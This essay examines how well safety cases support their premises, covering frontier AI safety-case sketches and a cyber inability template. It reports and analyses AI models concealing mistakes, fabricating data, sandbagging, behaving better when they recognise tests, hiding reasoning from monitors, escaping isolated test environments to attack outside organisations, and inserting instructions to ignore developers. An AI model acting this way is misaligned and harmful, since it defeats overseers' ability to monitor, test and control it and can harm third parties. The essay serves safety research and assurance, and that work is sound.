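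One participant in these interviews said their organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed before, of which about 12 were hard to fix. Since the earlier safety cases had missed these problems, this is better evidence than a general impression that defeaters are helpful. However, it is one person's recollection, and the team may have found some of the problems because it was taking another careful look. No second team spent the same time reviewing the case in the ordinary way for comparison.

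Participants also said that in any search for weak premises, nobody knows when to stop. One participant was uneasy about how much the industry relies on review by colleagues, the only method all 19 had used.

### A benefit that few have tested

Habli and colleagues argue that this lack of evidence extends to safety cases as a whole. Researchers have spent decades on notations, tools, formal logic and calculation methods, but have seldom checked whether a company gains more safety from writing a safety case than from putting the same effort into something else. The main work on the question, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature and interviews. Reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully are, in their view, little more than detailed anecdotes.

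They point out that few safety activities have better evidence, and they do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Evidence is hard to gather because accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and no manager will pay two teams to assure the same aircraft by different methods. A safety case also affects many other parts of a project, so holding everything else constant in an experiment might remove the conditions under which it helps or harms.

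Habli and colleagues propose that researchers explain, step by step, how a method is supposed to improve safety, and compare that explanation with a rival one. They outline an example comparing three ways to justify airborne software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the standard set of documents under DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Researchers would first look for better understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, then for fewer safety events over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to familiar software for wheel brakes but help with software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot.

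Five years of events on a few aircraft would probably be too little data to detect a difference, so the earlier outcome is more useful. They think case studies in companies are more feasible than experiments. A case study could show whether engineers change a design after writing down an assumption, but, as in the story of the 25 problems, nobody would know what another method would have found.

The remedies for unsupported premises have the following support:

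| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Separate confidence arguments | Worked examples and the proposers' preliminary experience, without figures |
| Context used only for explanation | Reasoning, a reworked example and two imagined reviews |
| Side-claims | Reasoning and worked examples |
| Search for defeaters | Reports from practitioners, and studies in which people judged defeaters proposed by language models |
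| Calculated confidence | One experiment with students, one survey of experts, and counterexamples to nine of twelve techniques |

The case for stricter context and side-claims rests on argument alone. Separate confidence arguments are also supported by their proposers' preliminary experience. There is more experience with searching for defeaters, but nobody has compared it with an ordinary review of the same length. Calculated confidence has been scrutinised most, with mostly unfavourable results, although nobody has independently tested the rules from December 2025.

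None of these studies is a controlled experiment with planted flaws, which would be the obvious way to compare the methods. Diemert and colleagues list five earlier studies of practitioners, of which two used interviews and three used questionnaires. Their list might not include a laboratory experiment with students, but the gap is still surprising, since software engineering researchers have long tested code reviewers by planting errors for them to find.

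### An experiment that would decide

The experiment should have independent teams write the arguments from the same design documents, without knowing where the flaws are. If researchers instead took a GSN argument with a hidden false premise and rewrote it with side-claims, they would have to state the premise themselves, which would reveal the flaw they wanted reviewers to find.

1. Researchers choose several systems that failed because of a false or missing premise, such as an incomplete hazard list or an outdated definition. They remove the names and all mention of the failure. They also prepare a corrected version of each system to measure false alarms.
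2. They assign teams at random to ordinary GSN, GSN with confidence arguments, GSN with Graydon's rule for context, or Assurance 2.0. All teams get the same number of hours. Researchers record whether each finished argument states the faulty premise and what support it offers.
3. Practising assessors then review the arguments, also for equal hours. Half review in their usual way, and half must search for defeaters. A further group gets only the design documents and performs a hazard analysis, as Leveson would prefer.
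4. Judges who do not know which method anyone used compare the reported problems with the known flaws. They count how many of the flaws each person found, how serious those were, and how many reported problems were not real.
5. Some assessors also enter confidence figures. Researchers check whether different assessors obtain similar results, and whether the calculated figure is lower for the faulty system than for the corrected one.

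The last step includes testing whether different people get similar results from the same technique. Graydon and Holloway proposed this test as a requirement for claiming that a technique measures confidence. They also suggested comparing different but acceptable arguments for the same system, and this design would produce such arguments anyway.

Comparing two review methods would take a manageable number of assessors. Suppose each assessor looks for ten flaws, and ordinary review finds 40% of them while a better method finds 55%. If assessors differ moderately in skill, about 30 in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 60 is roughly three times the number of people Diemert and colleagues interviewed. Comparing all the methods at once would take a few hundred assessors, so researchers would do better to start by comparing defeaters with ordinary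 review, where there is already some sign of a benefit.

If the assessors who had only the design documents found the most flaws, that would be the first direct support for Leveson's objection. If Assurance 2.0 teams stated the faulty premise more often than GSN teams but supported it no better, side-claims would have made the weakness easier to see without removing it. If assessors found many more flaws when they had to look for defeaters, regulators would have a reason to require that search whatever notation the author used. But volunteers in an experiment have no deadline and no product to sell, so they would probably search harder than a company's own engineers.

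## What frontier AI safety cases take for granted

Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, are so new that most published examples are sketches. Researchers made the first detailed proposals in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute adopted safety cases as a research topic the same year. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. Many of the doubtful premises in these documents are explicit, so the harder task is to find out what supports each one.

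### Three sketches and two company documents

The earliest of the three sketches, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A scheming model would pursue goals its developers did not intend while hiding its aims and abilities. Balesni and colleagues propose three arguments that a developer could make:

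- The model is not capable of scheming.
- The model could not cause serious harm by scheming.
- Safeguards around the model would prevent unacceptable harm even if it tried to get past them.

For each argument, they describe the evidence that tests could supply and the assumptions that would have to hold. They conclude that developers had not yet confidently met many of these assumptions. The first argument has weakened the most since then. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, models tried to conceal mistakes and made up missing historical data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* (2026). It would now be difficult to argue that such models cannot deceive, although hiding a mistake falls far short of having a secret plan.

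In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The argument has four main claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
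2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The fourth claim is demanding even if the agent is rarely dishonest. If the agent completes 10,000 tasks and is dishonest in 0.1% of them, the company receives ten dishonest results and has to show that these could not cause serious harm, even in combination.

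In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer has testers try to evade safeguards meant to stop people from using an AI model to do harm, and measures how much effort this takes. A mathematical model then estimates how far that effort would deter real attackers. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the testers match those attackers. If one attacker publishes a working method, everyone else may need minutes instead of weeks. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by having the developer keep updating the estimate while the AI model is in use.

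Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report (2025) assesses a real model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. It based this mainly on two stated claims, that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It was only moderately confident in these claims. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, agreed with the conclusion but not with every part of the argument. Anthropic has since made risk reports a regular part of its safety policy.

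OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) contains guidelines for a safety case, not a finished one. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

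OpenAI has also invited outsiders to examine some of the premises. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions.
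- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Together, these documents touch on five premises that a safety argument for a frontier model is likely to need. For each premise, the table shows where one of the documents places it. The "York example" is a short GSN argument that Feakins and colleagues wrote to illustrate their approach.

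| Premise | Document | Where it stands | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of ways to cause harm is complete | York example | Unwritten; the argument covers two hazards out of many | None |
| Testing or training brought out everything the model can do | Debate sketch | A condition on how the company trains the agent | Left to future research |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Debate sketch | A main claim | Further training while the agent is in use |
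| The test environment is isolated | OpenAI's guidelines | A safeguard that developers should put in place | Repeated attempts to break out |
| The model's written reasoning reflects what it does | Apollo's assessment | A claim, in the weaker form that reasoning behind subversion is detectable | An outside investigation |

### The list of harms

Developers first have to decide which harms count. Feakins and colleagues quote an influential 2024 paper by Clymer and others that defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that cost $50 billion and injured nobody would therefore meet the first definition but not the second. Feakins and colleagues also ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal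 becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee billions of dollars in damage, and who decides this.

OpenAI's method of choosing what to track leaves a larger gap. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards did not yet meet the criteria, so OpenAI put them into a separate research category.

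It makes sense to require that a risk be measurable before setting a numerical threshold for it, but a danger can exist even if engineers can't measure it. A safety argument that covered only the three tracked areas would omit the behaviours most likely to invalidate its evidence, since a model that sandbags can appear harmless in all three.

Outsiders also doubt that a list is enough. The September guidelines include an item on the completeness of residual risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, responds that he continues "to worry about the enumeration pattern". He does not elaborate, but he presumably worries that a developer can address every risk on the list and still miss the one that matters, as happened with hazard H4. The guidelines also provide for dissents through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already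 failed and explain why. This is close to a search for defeaters, and it is the item most likely to add something to the list.

The York example has the same weakness. Its top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the supporting argument covers only two hazardous events: deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Feakins and colleagues describe these as two of many possible events, and an illustration can't cover everything. But an author who copied the structure would also copy the jump from addressing identified hazards to ruling out all catastrophic impact.

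### Whether tests bring out full capability

A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or it may have lacked the right tools, had too little time or deliberately underperformed. Every argument from inability therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to rule out these other explanations.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), in which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden skill without the password. This method was less reliable without good demonstrations, which may be unavailable if a model is better at the task than any human. So the premise has reasonable support for skills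 that people can demonstrate, and much less for superhuman ones. The researchers also trained these models to hide their skills, and a model that hid its abilities strategically might respond differently to the same further training.

This is a particular problem for the first argument in the scheming sketch. A scheming model hides its abilities by definition, so a model that fails a test of the skills needed for scheming could be either harmless or scheming successfully. Developers need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as results from the kind of further training Greenblatt and colleagues used.

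Buhl and colleagues face the same problem at an earlier stage. They require "exploration guarantees", meaning assurance that the agent tried a wide enough range of behaviour during training. Otherwise the agent could avoid trying certain behaviour, and training couldn't reward or correct it. They list this among the unsolved research problems.

The claim that an environment is isolated can also depend on elicitation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continually trying to escape its training environments and reach the internet. This is a much more demanding test than human inspection of the design. But if the models held back, the environment would look more secure than it is.

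### Behaviour in tests and in use

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company had allowed limited internal use of the model and says that it paused access. A model that works for many hours has more opportunities to take an unwanted action than one that answers a single question, so tests on short tasks may not reveal these failures.

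OpenAI concluded that tests should match real use in both the kinds of task and their length. It turned the observed failures into new tests and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. This is useful evidence because it connects test results to later behaviour. However, the new tests cover only the kinds of failure that somebody noticed, and the next model may work on longer tasks than any in the tests.

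The model may also be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both the models and the tests have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 recognise a test.

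A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced measured scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they treat the remaining scheming as a risk that a developer might accept. But in that study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models misbehaved less when they realised they were being tested, and that this accounted for part of the improvement.

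Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and u its rate in the others. The measured rate is

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × u.

If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in them, a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.5% means that it misbehaves in 5% of the tests it does not recognise. The 5% figure is more relevant to ordinary use, where the model may seldom suspect a test, so a developer who accepts a residual risk of 0.5% may be accepting a risk of 5%.

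OpenAI's guidelines now advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set "blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A threshold turns the premise that models don't recognise tests into a claim that can fail, which is better than leaving it unwritten. Recognition will be hard to measure, though, because the easiest sign to count is a model writing that it thinks it is being tested, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

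Tests can still find serious problems. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more willing to go beyond its authorisation, in internal tests. Evidence of bad behaviour in a test is easier to trust than evidence of good behaviour, because a model has little reason to fake a failure of this kind.

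### Isolation of the test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

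Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has revealed a similar incident.

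These incidents did not refute a claim in any of the three sketches, which concern hypothetical systems. They did show that staff at several companies had run tests on the belief that an environment was isolated when it was not. The harm was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe, since the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. A safety argument restricted to severe harm could have remained true throughout the attack. (OpenAI does state that its safeguards address many lesser risks too.)

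An isolated environment protects both the outside world and the validity of the test. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. A model that learns this can produce the answers testers want, so its results are no longer good evidence of what it can or will do. A failure of isolation can therefore also weaken the premises about capability and behaviour.

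OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, during which it said it was hardening its research environments and extending its monitoring. In September it disclosed that models had communicated across training environments that it had meant to keep separate. The same month, after engineers had spent two months concentrating on this premise, an agent got past the company's internet restrictions again, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

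The company no longer wants an argument to depend on isolation alone. It trains frontier models without live internet access and adds monitoring and other layers of protection, so that one layer can stop what another misses. But multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently, as with redundant channels in a machine, and a capable model may use the same skill against every layer. A safety case that relies on several layers therefore needs a claim about how independent their failures are, and evidence for it.

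OpenAI also says it relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, because that is when it is least certain of a model's alignment. So the premise that failed twice in 2026 is most important when the company can rely least on anything else.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to check it for signs of trouble. This depends on what OpenAI calls "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Assuming that a model is monitorable is weaker than assuming that its written reasoning is complete and accurate. A safety case might need only the weaker assumption, provided that the model can't plan something dangerous without writing down enough to reveal it.

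The stronger premise is false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model changed its answer to follow a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. But using a hint takes very little thought, while a long attack involves many steps, and a model may have to write at least some of them down.

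The weaker premise may also be getting harder to support, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability was lower for GPT-6 Astra. A known risk is that training could teach a model to hide its thinking. If the automated graders that assign rewards can read the reasoning and penalise bad intentions, a model may learn to leave those intentions out of its reasoning but still act on them. OpenAI's guidelines therefore advise developers to keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders.

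Some misbehaviour does leave readable traces. An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra wrote improper instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found these because they were in plain text. Such cases can't show how many others left no trace. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's warning that the six incidents it disclosed in September were not a full account and did not indicate how common such behaviour is. The company acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public.

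The value of Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, therefore depends on how detectable such attempts are. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion, and monitoring then finds nothing.

| Chance that monitoring would have detected an attempt | Remaining probability of an attempt |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
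| 10% | 9.1% |

In the last row, a clean record gives the assessor almost no information, so Apollo was right to list detectability as a separate claim. In Assurance 2.0 terms, it is a side-claim for the step from "monitors found no attempts" to "there were no attempts".

### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think the frontier AI literature has borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method. Their main complaint is that the literature concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, whereas developers in industries such as aviation start the safety case alongside the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They also say the literature presents the model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it.

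They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but tests are only one part of the safety argument. An engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. For an AI model, comparable decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data or avoiding designs whose reasoning people can't read.

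An argument of the form "we looked and found nothing" needs most of the five premises: that the developer looked for the right harms, that the model showed its full abilities, that it did not behave better because it was being watched, and that its reasoning would have revealed a problem. An argument from design needs them less. If a model never learned some dangerous fact, testers don't have to worry that it is hiding that knowledge. But Feakins and colleagues accept that developers can't remove all such information from a vast body of training data, and their own example then adds training to make the model refuse. Developers would have to test whether the refusals hold, and those tests would rely on the same premises.

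The York researchers also criticize notation in which evidence supports a claim with no argument in between, as in a template for arguing that a model can't assist cyberattacks. They also object to a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

OpenAI's guidelines, published several months later, address half of the complaint about timing by requiring documentation during training, well before release. But they cover only reinforcement learning and exclude the use of models inside or outside the company, so a safety case that followed them would be another of the partial cases Feakins and colleagues dislike. By November, OpenAI was describing a process that runs from research through internal use to public release, with a safety review before a model moves to each next stage. A safety case that covered the same stages would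 come closer to what Feakins and colleagues want.

Developers and their research partners can reply that they list the gaps openly in these early documents. Balesni and colleagues state that many of their assumptions remain unmet, Buhl and colleagues identify the research problems their argument depends on, and OpenAI calls its guidelines initial. This is a good reply to the charge that notation lets authors hide weak premises. Unlike readers of the Nimrod safety case, readers of the debate sketch know what is missing. The reply is weaker against the complaint about timing, because acknowledging a gap does not close it before the company has to decide whether to continue training.

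It is also unclear how much support would be enough. British safety regulation asks operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle helps with AI systems that have a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, where the severity seems infinite, but it is hard to see how. If the possible loss is unlimited, almost no precaution is disproportionate, so a developer following the principle could never stop adding precautions.

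Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, argued in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should report on the level of risk instead. This is close to Leveson's objection and to Haddon-Cave's proposal for "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Anthropic took the alternative approach in its pilot report, where it could conclude that the risk was "not negligible". That conclusion would be awkward in a safety case whose top goal declares the system acceptably safe. But Anthropic still needed claims about the model's goals and abilities, and those claims depend on tests just as they would in a safety case.

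Whatever the form, someone outside the company has to be able to check the support. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects what readers can conclude. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

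## One frontier AI argument examined by each method

An inability argument claims that an AI model is too weak to cause serious harm, even if nobody restricts what it does. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It supports a claim about cyber risk with the model's score on a set of exercises. The argument is a demanding test of the methods because Goemans, Buhl and colleagues already wrote out most of its premises, and any that remain were easy to miss.

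### The cyber inability template

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues support it in four steps, using Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation:

1. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use familiar techniques, and novel ones that AI might make possible. Tests deal with the conventional attacks. For novel attacks, the developer relies on watching for them after release and, if necessary, taking the model offline.
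2. They describe conventional attacks by means of risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spare, uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of an apprentice, who has one to three years of experience in cybersecurity.
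3. They choose proxy tasks, since nobody can try a model out on a working power station. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether it can discover flaws and another whether it can exploit them.
4. They compare the test results with a baseline. The model passes as safe if it scores no higher than apprentices do.

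Each level also includes a side-claim that the step is sound. Three of the eight side-claims have no support: that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack, that only the choice of tasks and the pass mark affect whether the proxy tasks are adequate, and that testers can underestimate a model in only two ways.

Goemans and colleagues call this early template a proof of concept and accept that some of its claims could turn out to be false. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents a simpler inability argument and warns that it might not be sound even for near-term systems.

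The conclusion is now false for some models. OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, which is far beyond an apprentice's ability. The argument had probably failed earlier for OpenAI's strongest models, since the company had treated a model as High in cyber capability in February. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), pointed to stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. A developer whose model is this capable has to argue from safeguards, though it may still be able to argue from inability for weaker models.

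The argument depends heavily on two premises, that the risk models cover the ways harm could come about and that elicitation is adequate. If either is false, the model could be dangerous even if every score in the safety case is accurate.

### Reading the definitions into the claims

Graydon's rule that context should only explain terms applies to GSN's context elements, which this notation lacks. But Goemans and colleagues capitalise their technical terms and define them in an appendix, which is close to what he wanted. A reviewer can therefore apply his test by reading each claim with the definitions in place of the terms.

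"Uplift" means using the AI system to raise an attacker's ability to that of a higher tier. With this written out, the claim about conventional attacks is only that no attacker moves up a tier. It does not cover three cases:

- An attacker stays at the same level but carries out a hundred attacks instead of one.
- A well-resourced state uses the model. It is already in the top tier, so by definition nothing can uplift it.
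- The model attacks on its own, with no human attacker to help.

Goemans and colleagues mention the first and third cases as subjects for further research, and in 2024 they considered autonomous attacks speculative. The diagram does not show that the argument leaves these cases out.

The test also refutes a premise they thought too obvious to need evidence, that every attack is either conventional or novel. They describe the two as opposites, but they define a conventional attack as one that uses techniques people understand well and currently observe, and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition.

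The pass mark also does not quite match the claim that the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level, because a model that scores exactly as well as an apprentice passes the test.

The key term for elicitation is "prosaic underelicitation", which means putting in less effort than the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably make. Whether elicitation was adequate therefore depends on which attackers the risk model lists. Tests that match the efforts of a data analyst with $1,000 may be far too weak for a criminal company, but the elicitation still counts as adequate if nobody listed the company.

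Replacing every term clarifies what the claims mean, so a reviewer learns that the testers were supposed to match the attacker's efforts, but not whether they did.

### Writing out the side-claims

Goemans and colleagues already state that the developer must justify its choice of risk models. They advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern in the other risk models.

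Assurance 2.0 would require the author to make this step deductive by adding a premise, something like "if the model cannot enable the easiest risk models, it cannot enable any others". That premise is doubtful, because the attacks that need the least skill are not necessarily the first ones that AI makes easier. An expert can divide an attack into small tasks, give the model the ones it is good at and notice when its answers are wrong, so a model that is useless to a data analyst may save an expert weeks. Goemans and colleagues themselves point out that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model that is more capable than the attacker working with the model directly.

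The elicitation argument has side-claims at two levels. Concluding that the model lacks the ability because it scored badly requires the side-claim that the testers did not underestimate it. Goemans and colleagues divide this into two subclaims, that the testers made enough effort and that the model was not sandbagging. This division requires a further side-claim, that too little effort and sandbagging are the only key sources of error, which is one of the three side-claims without support.

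The argument could fail in at least one other way. Six months after release, somebody could invent a way of prompting models that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The testers would still have made enough effort by the template's definition, and the model would not have sandbagged, but the test result would no longer show what an attacker can get from the model. The author could add a subclaim that the pass mark leaves enough room for such inventions, supported by evidence of how much they usually add to what an attacker can get.

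So the side-claim on elicitation directly revealed a missing case. The side-claim about conventional and novel attacks, by contrast, was stated from the start, along with the judgement that it was logically true. Rechecking the definitions showed that it was not, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

### Marking claim points and listing deficits

At a claim point, the author has to show that the evidence is both trustworthy and appropriate. Goemans and colleagues took their risk models mainly from a 2024 report by Nevo and others, with advice from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Nevo's report is about protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft and misuse. Even if the report is trustworthy, the author would still have to argue that its scale of attackers is appropriate for people who use a model through an ordinary account. The scale ranks attackers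 by their skill and resources, so it does not cover the AI model itself.

For elicitation, the proposed evidence includes adherence to published guidelines, independent review of the test transcripts, audits of the developer's quality management, and further training of the model on examples of success. The audits show how the two tests differ. They can make the evidence more trustworthy by showing that the testers worked in an orderly way, but they provide almost no information about what the model can do.

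An author who listed the assurance deficits would find at least these:

- An attacker, particularly a state, may have a private collection of security flaws on which to train the model.
- Some attackers have reasons to keep successful techniques secret, so testers may not know about them.
- Testers may stop too soon. Goemans and colleagues advise them to continue until their efforts bring diminishing returns, but poor returns from one approach are weak evidence about an approach nobody has tried.

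Goemans and colleagues answer the first two by setting the pass mark conservatively. This is sensible, but the same margin has to cover both deficits. If the margin is 15 points, and private data and secret techniques together add 20, the model crosses the line. Their template contains no evidence about the size of either effect, and an author who had to argue that the remaining deficit is acceptable would quickly notice this.

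Claim points work best here on premises that already have some evidence. They could also have helped the author notice that the case of a model acting alone was missing, but only if the author had asked whether the scale of attackers was appropriate instead of relying on the reputation of the people who produced it.

### Searching for defeaters

The template includes eight defeaters. One concerns the risk models, because governments may keep methods of attack secret. Three concern elicitation: testers cannot see every enhancement attackers use, attackers may have better data, and a scheming model might resist the training meant to bring out its abilities.

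None of the eight defeaters covers the possibility that the model might attack without being asked. Goemans and colleagues mention this possibility in their conclusion, among suggestions for future research, but they do not attach it to a claim, so it has no effect on the top claim. In Assurance 2.0, a defeater on the risk models would have left the top claim unsupported until somebody dealt with it.

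The attack on Hugging Face confirmed this doubt, because no human attacker had directed OpenAI's agents. OpenAI now treats a model's own unauthorised actions as one of two pathways to severe cyber harm, alongside malicious users. It tested whether models would try to compromise the surrounding security systems when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests. Astra did not try in any. A developer who made the 2024 argument for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore list the human attackers accurately but fail to address a hazard that had already occurred.

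A search for defeaters directed at elicitation might also find that the score does not record everything the model did. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During the test, the model also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about, which anyone who looked only at the score would have missed. Goemans and colleagues recommend independent review of the transcripts, which would answer this defeater if the reviewers read closely enough.

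How much a search finds depends on who does it and when. In 2024, a reviewer with hacking experience would probably have asked about secret techniques, and one with experience of autonomous agents would have asked about the model's own actions.

### Recording the sign that a premise has failed

For novel attacks, the template already contains something like Leveson's leading indicators. The developer watches for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and has another for taking the model offline. There is no comparable plan for the two premises about conventional attacks, but a developer could write one:

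| Premise | Sign that it has failed | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| The risk models cover the ways harm could come about | An attack or near miss involving the model that matches none of them | Treat the top claim as unsupported, add the risk model and test for it |
| Elicitation was adequate | Someone uses a new tool or better data to get a score above the pass mark | Restrict access and repeat the tests with the new technique |

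Astra provides an example of such a sign. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI stated that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capability. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests. It confirmed the capability 25 days later, and delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime. An inability premise for Astra would have failed visibly before any customer had the model.

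This was a favourable case, because the developer was testing an unreleased model and the results were striking. Signs that elicitation fell short are harder to catch, because a criminal group that gets more out of a released model than the testers did has good reason to keep quiet. For risk models, the first sign may be the harm itself, as it was for Hugging Face.

The response can fail too. Goemans and colleagues list developers' strong incentives to keep a model on the market as a defeater. They also note that nobody can effectively recall a model whose weights are public.

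Their remark about sandbagging shows why the record should include dates. In 2024 they judged current models very unlikely to be capable of it. That was reasonable, but a developer who copied the template in 2026 would be applying a 2024 judgement to newer models. If someone maintained the safety case for as long as the system was in use, as Feakins and colleagues want, that person would at least be responsible for checking whether the judgement still held.

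### A number for elicitation

The following figures are invented. Suppose that good test results would make inability 0.9 likely if elicitation was adequate, and that an assessor rates the side-claim of adequate elicitation at 0.6. Under the rule for evidence in Assurance 2.0, confidence in inability is

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

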